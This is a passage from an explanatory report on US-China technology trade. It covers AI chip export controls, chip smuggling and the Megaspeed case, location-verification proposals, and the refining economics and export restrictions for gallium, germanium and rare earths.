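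The second main change is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor, although the limit on serving Chinese customers applies to both.

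The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip.

Enforcement now depends on data-centre operators finding out who owns their customers. That can be difficult, but an operator has a continuing relationship with the people who rent its chips, whereas a distributor may never hear from a buyer again.

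China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November that the rule interferes with normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025.

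If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would have the processing power of about 940,000 H20s. A fairly small amount of smuggling could therefore undo much of what the United States gained by allowing only weaker chips, but the estimate's range is too wide to say how much.

The largest case under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips Megaspeed bought may have gone to China. The amount diverted, if any, is unknown.

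Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the case before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that Megaspeed had not diverted any.

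Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting the company's data centres. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public because he had earlier said that Nvidia had found no evidence of chips reaching China.

Huang's testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because the admission was against his company's interests, but it does not show the scale. His statements about Megaspeed deserve less weight, since Nvidia could face legal consequences if it had known of any diversion.

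The hearing drew extra attention because Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly consider a Chinese intelligence asset. He denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was an agent. He had resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors.

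Lutnick is due to appear at a hearing before the same Senate committee on 17 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

Both acts are in the draft defence bills alongside the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, the ban would last until at least the end of June 2028.

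BIS already refuses most applications to sell such chips, so the act would change little at first. It would mainly stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales as he did H200 sales. An earlier House version would also have given Congress 30 days to review and block individual licences, much as it can with arms sales. According to Faisal, the administration could still consider H200 sales case by case.

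The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in China.

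Nvidia has developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate could help locate chips and detect smuggling. Location checks would give inspectors a much better idea where to look. They would not show who was renting the chips, so the remote-access rule would still be necessary.

On 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three chip bills to the defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

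### Would more sales make China dependent?

Huang has argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market, and in an April 2026 podcast interview he called giving it up a disservice to the country. The case for selling is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for CUDA, while a ban leads them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers instead. Washington could also threaten to cut off a country that relied on American chips.

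Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Another analyst, Chen Jing, said Chinese processors could already handle many inference tasks (running finished models). Programmers have adapted open-source software so that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model can run on Huawei's chips. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in showing that American controls don't work, but anyone can check the software because it is public.

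Beijing's behaviour is the main problem with the argument. China discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them, and then held back imports of the H200. A government that limits imports to avoid dependence will not become dependent just because Washington is willing to sell. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, but they need their government's permission to import them.

Opponents of sales argue that each chip adds to the computing power available for Chinese AI, including any military use. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500. By that measure, 880,000 H200s would equal about 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, more than the 600,000 to 800,000 accelerators Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Even the 80,000 to 96,000 chips implied by Nvidia's sales in one quarter would equal 13 to 20 per cent of Huawei's output for the year by the same measure.

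H200s also come with the memory that Chinese companies find hardest to get. Each has six stacks of HBM3E, so 880,000 H200s would contain about 5.3 million stacks. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT would have to start more than 21 million stacks to produce as many. Approving H200 sales therefore works directly against the control on high-bandwidth memory.

Tao also cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia's chips could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. That forecast also assumes limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so the chip controls would explain only part of any gap.

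The memory shortage currently keeps Huawei and its competitors from making many more chips. A Chinese company that buys an H200 is therefore unlikely to leave a Huawei chip unsold, and the sale mostly adds to China's total computing power. The case against selling is stronger while the shortage lasts, probably through 2027. If Chinese chipmakers later had more accelerators than they could sell, imports would take customers and revenue from them, and Huang's argument would be stronger.

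## Gallium and germanium: how refining became the chokepoint

China struggles to make advanced AI chips, but it refines most of the world's supply of several metals that foreign makers of electronics and weapons need. In 2025 it produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and 91 per cent of its primary germanium metal. (Primary metal comes from ore or industrial residues, not scrap.) In August 2023, ten months after the first broad American chip controls, China began requiring export licences for both. Many countries have ores that contain these metals, but few have refiners that recover them.

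### From the ground to the refinery

Akimitsu calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by country for reserves, mining and refining. Reserves are the part of a mineral deposit that a company could extract profitably at current prices, so they grow when prices rise. The last two columns compare China's share of refining in Akimitsu's data with newer figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), summarised in BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026).

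| Mineral | Reserves HHI | Mining HHI | Refining HHI | China's refining share, Akimitsu | China's refining share, IEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% | 47% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% | 94% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% | 76% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% | 84% (magnet metals) |

The supply of all four minerals becomes more concentrated at each stage. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of graphite. It has 1.3 per cent of cobalt reserves but refines more than three-quarters of cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either.

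Akimitsu takes the reserve and mining figures from the US Geological Survey (USGS), so only the IEA's figures provide an independent check. Those figures support the pattern for copper and graphite. For rare earths, Akimitsu's refining share is out of date. New plants in the United States and higher output in Malaysia cut the top refiner's share from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). Even at 84 per cent, China alone would contribute 7,056 points to the index, well above the score for mining.

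The evidence for cobalt is weaker. Akimitsu's refining score is just the square of China's 79 per cent share. Using the IEA's figure of 76 per cent, China would contribute 5,776 points, barely more than the mining score of 5,562. Cobalt refining is therefore only slightly more concentrated than mining, but most of it takes place in China, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt.

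New mines alone do little to reduce dependence on China for processing. BOFIT reports that the IEA expects China's share of natural graphite mining to fall from 80 to about 53 per cent by 2035, while its share of battery-grade processing stays above 90 per cent. Much of the graphite from new mines elsewhere would still go to China for processing.

### Why refining concentrates

The IEA finds that a refinery costs 20 to more than 150 per cent more to build outside the dominant country, and about 50 per cent more on average to run. Equipment, construction, feedstock and energy all contribute to the difference. Large Chinese plants can also spread fixed costs over more output, and their engineers have two decades of experience with the processes.

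Cheap electricity can matter more than geology in determining where a material is produced. Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth, and synthetic graphite comes from petroleum coke, an oil-refining residue, but making either takes a lot of electricity. China makes 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal and 91 to 94 per cent of its battery-grade synthetic graphite, compared with 78 per cent of mined graphite. Akimitsu notes that Western silicon smelters closed when their power prices rose.

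Many refiners use strong acids or alkalis and produce toxic waste. Their costs are lower in countries that tolerate more pollution. The IEA lists slow permitting among the obstacles to new plants, but its cost figures do not show how much of China's advantage comes from looser rules.

The Chinese state has supported investment along the whole supply chain for decades. Chinese companies also secure ore abroad. They invested roughly $120 billion in foreign mining between 2023 and 2025, according to an IEA estimate that BOFIT cites.

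The small market for metals such as gallium further discourages competitors. At China's domestic price of about $300 a kilogram, the world's primary gallium output of 900 tonnes would be worth $270 million a year, less than TSMC's average daily revenue in 2025. A single 100-tonne plant would add 11 per cent to world supply and could push down the price its owners were counting on.

The established producer can also cut its price until the newcomer fails. Akimitsu argues that private companies therefore won't build a refinery unless they are sure of both raw material and customers, even if a second supplier would benefit the whole economy.

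### How refiners recover gallium

No one mines gallium as a main product. It occurs in tiny amounts in other ores, mostly bauxite, the ore of aluminium. *Gallium*, a USGS summary (Schnebele, 2026), gives bauxite's average gallium content as 50 parts per million, or 50 grams per tonne.

An alumina refinery dissolves crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda. The gallium in the bauxite dissolves too, because it is chemically similar to aluminium. The refinery then crystallises an aluminium compound out of the liquid and reuses the liquid on the next batch of bauxite, so gallium builds up with each cycle. To recover it, the refinery passes some of the liquid through a resin that captures the gallium, then washes the gallium off and turns it into metal. This metal is about 99.99 per cent pure, and specialist companies purify it further for semiconductors.

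A refinery's possible output follows from three numbers:

gallium output = bauxite processed × gallium content × share recovered

A refinery that processes 4 million tonnes of average bauxite a year and recovers half the gallium would produce 100 tonnes of gallium (4,000,000 × 0.00005 × 0.5), worth $30 million at $300 a kilogram. If it also made 2 million tonnes of alumina, that would earn $700 million at an assumed $350 a tonne. Its managers would not process more bauxite if the price of gallium doubled, and they might not think gallium worth recovering at all.

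A higher gallium price can increase supply only if more refineries respond by installing recovery equipment. Most have not. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, according to Akimitsu, but recover almost none of its gallium.

The first step, recovering primary gallium, is far more concentrated in China than later purification. S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026) estimates that factories outside China have about 38 per cent of the world's capacity for high-purity gallium, or roughly 250 tonnes a year. But these factories depend on primary metal that comes almost entirely from China, so their capacity gives buyers little protection from a Chinese embargo.

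### How gallium production outside China closed

Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Akimitsu reports that all three stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Ukraine probably stopped in 2022, the year Russia invaded. The United States has produced none since 1987. By 2025 the only producers outside China were Russia, with about 6 tonnes, and Japan, with about 3 tonnes.

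Each producer stopped making the metal because it was easier to buy. Madeleine King, Australia's resources minister, gave the same reason for her country's lack of production, saying in *Press conference launching gallium project* that gallium had been "freely available on the open international market".

The closed plants may still have some value. Schnebele estimates that Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine together have about 100 tonnes a year of unused capacity. S&P Global expects reopened plants to have some of the lowest costs outside China, because their owners have less to build.

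But China has far more unused capacity. Its refiners could have made about 1,600 tonnes in 2025 but made only 900. The unused 700 tonnes is nearly twice the 386 tonnes of total capacity that S&P Global expects outside China by 2030. China could therefore flood the market without adding capacity.

New plants outside China would struggle to survive such a price war. S&P Global estimates that they need $620 to $700 a kilogram to cover all their costs and earn a normal return, and $420 to $460 to keep running once built. If China exported gallium at its domestic price of about $300, a finished plant would lose at least $120 on every kilogram, even if its owners wrote off the cost of construction.

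### Germanium from zinc and coal ash

Germanium is another by-product. It occurs in some zinc ores and collects in the residues from zinc smelting. It also occurs in some deposits of lignite, a soft brown coal, and remains in the ash when power stations burn the coal. Refiners convert the germanium in these residues and ash into germanium tetrachloride, a liquid they can purify by distillation. Optical fibre makers use the tetrachloride, while other customers need germanium dioxide or metal.

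A typical zinc smelter earns so little from germanium compared with zinc that its owner has little reason to invest in recovering it, according to S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026). Umicore in Belgium makes most of the primary germanium metal produced outside China and gets some of its raw material from mining waste in the Congo. Canada recovers germanium from Alaskan zinc concentrate but sells it as germanium dioxide rather than metal.

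Germanium supply from the American zinc industry has responded weakly to price. Mines in central Tennessee with germanium-rich ore closed in November 2023, and they stayed shut even as the average European price of germanium metal nearly tripled, from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. A higher germanium price also cannot replenish the ore at Alaska's Red Dog mine, where zinc output is falling because the mine is near the end of its life, according to USGS's *Zinc* (2026).

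### What AI hardware uses these metals for

AI processors are made of silicon, so a gallium embargo would not directly stop TSMC from making them. The gallium in AI hardware is mostly in the parts around the processor, though Akimitsu lists it among the "inputs to the chips".

Gallium nitride chips convert electricity to the low voltages that processors need and waste less of it than silicon chips do. Optical links between servers use lasers made from gallium arsenide and related compounds. Military radar uses gallium-based amplifiers, and Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium compounds in many defence applications. Other uses have some substitutes. For example, silicon can replace gallium arsenide in solar cells, and indium phosphide can replace it in some infrared lasers.

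S&P Global estimates that semiconductors account for about 61 per cent of world gallium demand. Another 36 per cent goes into rare-earth magnets, where gallium improves performance at high temperatures.

Data centres use germanium mainly in optical fibre, which takes about 40 per cent of germanium supply. Germanium dioxide in the fibre's core helps keep the light inside. Optical fibre prices have more than doubled because of AI construction, according to *Mid-Year Commodity Outlook for 2026* (Lawson, 2026). Night-vision and missile-targeting equipment also uses germanium, in lenses that transmit infrared light.

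Advanced silicon chips contain tiny amounts of germanium, because manufacturers add thin layers of silicon-germanium to some transistors to make current flow faster. A layer of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick across a whole 300-millimetre wafer would weigh about 0.02 grams, so a kilogram would be enough for about 50,000 wafers. Fabs waste much of the gas they use to deposit these layers, but they could still store several years' supply cheaply.

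### China's controls from 2023 to 2027

China's August 2023 licensing rules applied to exports to every country. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), exporters had to name a committed end user for each shipment, which made it hard for foreign traders to rebuild their stocks. South Korean buyers had stockpiled Japanese photoresist in 2019, but traders cannot do the same under the Chinese system unless they can name the final customer.

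On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China issued a notice with two clauses. The first banned exports of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The second banned most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to any American buyer, and required stricter checks on graphite exports.

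China suspended the second clause for a year in November 2025 as part of a wider truce with the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). On 24 November, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, extended it to 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to military users remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms.

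American civilian buyers can therefore apply for licences again, but the 2023 licensing system still applies to all buyers. A two-month extension gives the Americans little security, because a factory that orders in December may need another delivery in March.

S&P Global reports that China banned germanium exports to Japan in January 2026. That would remove one of the main routes for Chinese metal, since Japan took 18 per cent of China's germanium metal exports in 2025.

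### Prices and rerouted trade

The table's gallium figures come from Schnebele and its germanium figures from Tolcin (2026), *Germanium*. Both sources are USGS summaries. The 2025 US import figures are estimates.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US imports of gallium metal (tonnes) | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Average value of those imports ($/kg) | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| US imports of germanium metal (tonnes) | 22 | 21 | 7 |
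| US imports of germanium dioxide (tonnes of germanium) | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| European price of germanium metal ($/kg) | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |
| China's exports of germanium metal, January–September (tonnes) | 36.7 | 18.8 | 7.5 |

American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, although China's ban was in force for most of the year. Japan and Russia together produced only about 9 tonnes of primary gallium. Even if all of it had gone to the United States, at least 16 tonnes of the imports must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or China. Some Chinese metal may have arrived directly after China suspended the ban in November, but much of it probably came through other countries. Canada and Germany had supplied 44 per cent of American gallium imports between 2021 and 2024 without producing any primary gallium, so these indirect routes existed before the ban.

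Germanium was harder to reroute. American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds, while imports of germanium dioxide rose. Tolcin thinks buyers were probably stocking up on dioxide before possible tariffs on Canadian goods. The United States imported 24 tonnes of germanium across both forms in 2025, a quarter less than in 2024.

China had cut its germanium exports to the whole world, which left other countries with less to resell. Its exports in the first nine months of 2025 were 79 per cent lower than in the same period of 2023. But Chinese producers' output rose by 9 per cent in 2025 and their stocks roughly doubled, according to Asian Metal's *Germanium Industry Annual Report 2025*.

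The higher price made up for much of the revenue China lost by exporting less. Valued at average European prices, its exports in those nine months fell 40 per cent, from about $51 million in 2023 to $31 million in 2025. Exporters may have received less than the European price, but even $51 million is trivial for China.

The gap between gallium prices inside and outside China has widened. In China, primary gallium rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, then fell to about $300. Outside China, the price reached about $2,100 in 2026, according to S&P Global. SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026) reports that high-purity gallium sold for around $2,350 in Europe in May. The IEA puts European prices at about five times Chinese prices for gallium and almost three times for germanium.

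The $2,100 gallium price is probably due more to China's worldwide export licensing system than to its December 2024 ban on exports to the United States. S&P Global attributes the price to the ban, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the price was still very high months after China suspended the ban. Licensing keeps gallium in China, where the surplus lowers the price, and leaves buyers elsewhere competing for what is exported.

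### What a complete cut-off would cost the United States

In November 2024, shortly before the ban, the USGS published a modeled estimate that American output would fall by about $3.4 billion if China stopped exporting gallium and germanium altogether. That is about 42 times the roughly $81 million the United States spent on imports of gallium metal, germanium metal and germanium dioxide in 2025.

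The loss from a gallium embargo would be large for the companies affected but little more than 0.01 per cent of American output. USGS researchers estimated a loss more than 100 times as large from a 30 per cent cut in the supply of neodymium, a rare earth, even though rare-earth refining is less concentrated than gallium production.

The actual ban was narrower than the one in the model, since Chinese exporters could still sell to other countries. American companies reported consuming 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and their stocks stayed level. This suggests that they faced higher costs but no general shortage. Particular military suppliers could still have had serious trouble that doesn't show up in these totals, and the $3.4 billion figure does not include the harm from late radar deliveries.

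### New gallium plants

S&P Global counts eight gallium projects outside China. It expects total capacity there to grow from 20 tonnes a year at the end of 2026 to 280 tonnes in 2028 and 386 tonnes in 2030, if every project succeeds. All four projects in the table would recover gallium at alumina refineries.

| Project | Planned output | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, Wagerup, Australia | 100 tonnes a year | Construction began in August 2026 |
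| METLEN, Greece | 50 tonnes a year | Under construction, due to start in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Rio Tinto and Indium Corporation, Arvida, Canada | 4-tonne pilot, then 40 tonnes a year | Pilot due in 2027, full plant by 2029 |
| Atalco, Gramercy, United States | Not given | $450 million of public and private investment |

The Wagerup gallium plant would supply about a tenth of world demand, according to Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026). The US Department of War is investing an estimated $174 million in the plant (Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa's alumina refinery*), and Australia has committed nearly A$70 million. First production is targeted for late 2026, according to S&P Global, but 2027 seems more realistic because the Australian Aluminium Council's *Groundbreaking event for Gallium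 Project in WA* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 August.

METLEN has agreed to sell up to 41 per cent of its gallium output under two contracts. The first covers a quarter of output, and the second, with a Japanese chemical company, covers up to 16 per cent (Semiconductor Today, *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*).

S&P Global forecasts that the 386 tonnes would cover only about a third of demand outside China and Russia in 2030, leaving a gap of 729 tonnes. The forecast overstates how much gallium foreign factories will need to buy, because it assigns gallium to the country that uses the finished product. A magnet made in China and sold in an American car counts as American demand, and China makes about 90 per cent of these magnets.

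American factories need much less. They used 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, and the gallium arsenide wafers they imported contained roughly another 53 tonnes. Together that is about 72 tonnes, less than Wagerup alone is due to produce. A few plants could therefore supply American chip and defence companies long before the world as a whole stopped depending on China, though those companies would still need foreign factories to make the wafers.

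### Why so little of the available gallium reaches the market

S&P Global estimates that alumina and zinc refineries outside China could supply more than three times current world gallium production if every suitable one recovered its gallium. Akimitsu cites a study that estimates the potential at five times current production, apparently counting refineries everywhere. Even at the lower estimate, refineries outside China could produce at least 2,700 tonnes a year, seven times the capacity planned for 2030.

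These estimates measure how much gallium passes through refineries, not whether recovering it would be profitable. Recovery would clearly be profitable at $2,100 a kilogram. If Wagerup could sell all its output at that price and run for $460 a kilogram, it would earn $164 million a year, nearly as much as the American government is investing in it. At $300 a kilogram, it would operate at a loss. Its owners have to decide on a plant meant to last about 20 years without knowing which price they will get, and China has more influence over that price than anyone else.

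King expects production at Wagerup to become more economic as supply grows. Costs may fall as operators gain experience, but more supply also lowers the price. Cleantech Group (2026), a consultancy, finds that none of the non-Chinese recovery methods it studied would match global costs within 15 years.

Governments could afford to cover the gap between China's domestic price and the $620 to $700 a kilogram that new plants need. The gap is $320 to $400 a kilogram. Covering it on 200 tonnes a year, roughly the capacity S&P Global thinks the higher price would support, would cost $64 million to $80 million a year. Governments could also build stockpiles, and the IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could hold reserves of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year.

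Even with funding, some of the new refineries may depend on China for the resin that captures the gallium, and China controls exports of that resin too. Producers in the United States and Europe make the resin on a small scale and could expand. The IEA also finds that makers of ultra-pure gallium rely on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers.

### New germanium supply and the fate of zinc smelters

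Capacity for primary germanium metal outside China is 31 tonnes a year. S&P Global expects it to reach 76 tonnes in 2028 and 126 tonnes by 2030, with the new capacity coming from Canada, the United States and South Korea. The 2030 capacity would meet about half of the demand left after recycling in countries other than China and Russia.

Two of the main sites are existing zinc smelters. Teck may invest up to C$850 million at Trail in British Columbia, with help from the Canadian government. Korea Zinc has bought the smelter at Clarksville, Tennessee, where it plans a $7.43 billion complex. The Clarksville site already holds about 620,000 tonnes of smelting residues containing germanium, gallium and indium, so the plant could start by processing those even if the nearby mines stayed shut.

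These plants should survive a price war better than gallium plants. They need a price of $2,100 to $2,300 a kilogram to justify construction but only $830 to $910 to keep running. The European price was $5,380 in October 2025. If the Chinese price was about a third of that, roughly $1,800, a fall in the European price to that level would discourage new projects without closing finished plants.

The bigger danger is that zinc smelters close. They traditionally earn a fee for turning mined concentrate into metal, but the IEA reports that concentrate is so scarce that these fees have turned negative. Smelters now rely more on income from by-products such as germanium, which gives them a stronger reason to recover it. But if a smelter closes because zinc is unprofitable, its germanium production stops too.

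## Rare earths and the 2025–2026 truce between China and the United States

Rare earths have much wider uses than gallium, whose world market is worth only a few hundred million dollars a year. Their uses range from car motors to missiles and chipmaking machines, and in 2025 China used its control of them to win concessions from Washington. As one concession, the United States suspended an export control that it had introduced for security reasons. The two countries agreed a truce in November 2025. On 9 November 2026 they extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

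### What rare earths do in a chip factory

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Chipmakers need them mostly for their machines, and few end up in the chips.

| Use in chipmaking | Main rare earths | Covered by China's 2025 controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets in the motors that position wafers and photomasks | Neodymium and praseodymium, often with dysprosium or terbium | Yes, if they contain dysprosium or terbium |
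| Powder for polishing wafers flat between layers | Cerium | No |
| Coatings that protect etching chambers from plasma | Yttrium | Yes |
| Lasers for inspecting and cutting wafers | Neodymium, ytterbium | Ytterbium only, now suspended |
| Targets, the discs of metal that supply atoms for thin films | Scandium, gadolinium, terbium | Yes |

Neodymium-iron-boron magnets are the strongest sold commercially, but they weaken as a motor heats up. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium helps them keep their strength.

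The yttrium-based coating in an etching chamber wears away slowly, so a fab that lost its supply of yttrium could keep running until it had to replace worn parts. A shortage might therefore take months to affect production.

### Why separation takes so many steps

Rare earths occur together in the same ores. Their atoms usually carry the same electric charge in solution and differ only slightly in size, so neighbouring elements react in almost the same way.

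Refiners separate rare earths by solvent extraction. They dissolve them in acid and stir in an oily liquid containing an extractant, a compound that binds some rare earths slightly more strongly than others. When the stirring stops, the oil rises to the top with a little more of one element in it. The refinery repeats this in a long row of tanks.

The separation factor, β, measures how much each stage changes the ratio of two elements:

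ratio after n stages = starting ratio × βⁿ

If β is 1.5, one stage turns an even mixture into a 60:40 mixture. Seventeen stages give a ratio of about 985 to 1 (1.5¹⁷), or 99.9 per cent purity. With a β of 10, three stages would be enough.

Real plants need more stages than this, because they have to purify both elements and no tank works perfectly. They also need a separate chain of tanks for each split, so ten products require nine chains. A full refinery can have hundreds of tanks and take months to settle into steady operation. This gives engineers who have already run one a big advantage, and most of them are in China.

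Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium are the hardest to get outside China. Most large mines in other countries, including Mountain Pass in California, produce mainly light ones such as cerium and neodymium. If dysprosium makes up 0.1 per cent of a mine's rare earths, the mine has to produce 1,000 tonnes of mixed oxides for every tonne of dysprosium oxide. Clays in southern China and Myanmar contain a larger share of heavy rare earths, and Chinese refineries process nearly all of that material.

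### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In 2010 a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near the disputed Senkaku Islands. China then informally stopped exporting rare earths to Japan, which bought more than 90 per cent of its supply from China, according to *Chained to China*, by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Japan released the boat's captain, and China never officially acknowledged a ban.

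Japan then set aside 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion) for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. By 2025 it had cut its dependence on China to 60 per cent, an average reduction of about two percentage points a year.

China also changed how it controls rare-earth exports. Smuggling had weakened its hold on them, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against its export quotas. The government cut the number of rare-earth producers from more than 100 to six by 2016 and passed an Export Control Law in 2020. When it restricted exports again in 2025, it had a formal licensing system and only a few large companies to supervise.

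### The April 2025 licences

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on goods from China and many other countries. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, as well as targets and some magnets, and applies to exports to every country.

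MOFCOM gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons for requiring the licences. The USCC calls them retaliation for the tariffs, and the timing strongly supports that view.

MOFCOM exempted electronic components and products made from the magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A foreign company could therefore import some finished Chinese electronics without a licence but would need one to import the magnets to make the same products itself. This gives factories in China an advantage over their foreign competitors.

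Exports slowed while officials worked through the applications, and in May China exported about three-quarters less magnet material than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan.

### The halt on chip-design software

In mid-May the United States and China agreed in Geneva to cut most of their new tariffs for 90 days. The United States also expected China's rare-earth exports to recover, and accused China of breaking the agreement when they did not.

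In late May the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the three main vendors of design software, that they needed licences to sell it to Chinese customers. The two governments met again in London in June, and China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July.

The halt lasted only about six weeks, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese designers would manage without American software. Many could probably have kept working for a while with copies they already had.

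### The American rule on affiliates

On 30 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security published *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a rule that greatly extended the reach of the Entity List. The list's restrictions would automatically apply to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed organisations. For example, they would cover a business owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

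Previously, a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying until BIS found the subsidiary and listed it too. The new rule closed that gap, but exporters now had to find out who owned their customers.

### China's October rules

On 9 October China announced six sets of controls. USCC sees them as both retaliation for the US affiliates rule and a way to gain leverage in trade talks. MOFCOM had probably prepared at least some of these detailed controls before the affiliates rule appeared.

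One notice added five rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* says this left only lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium uncontrolled. (The remaining rare earth, promethium, is radioactive and has almost no commercial market.)

Two notices targeted anyone trying to build a refinery outside China. They covered furnaces, extractants and other supplies, and the know-how to build, run and repair a plant. The United States had used the same approach in October 2022, when it restricted both parts for Chinese toolmakers and work by Americans at advanced Chinese fabs. The remaining notices covered industrial diamonds, batteries and graphite, and foreign-made goods.

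The notice on foreign-made goods, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), closely resembles several American rules.

| What the rule covers | American rules | China's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Usually above 25% of the value, but any amount for some chipmaking tools | From 0.1% of the value, for listed magnets, targets and parts |
| Foreign goods made with controlled technology | Direct products of specified US technology, or of plants that use it | Listed items made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
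| Companies owned by listed organisations | From 50% ownership | From 50% ownership |
| Logic chips | 16 or 14 nm and below | 14 nm and below |
| Layered memory chips | From 128 layers | From 256 layers |

The first two rows correspond to the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, as the law firm CMS explains in *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. Geopolitechs calls China's chip thresholds almost identical to the American ones, though China's threshold for memory chips is twice as many layers.

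China's value threshold had to be very low because rare earths make up so little of a product's cost. A $5,000 motor containing $5 of dysprosium reaches 0.1 per cent. A 25 per cent threshold would hardly ever apply.

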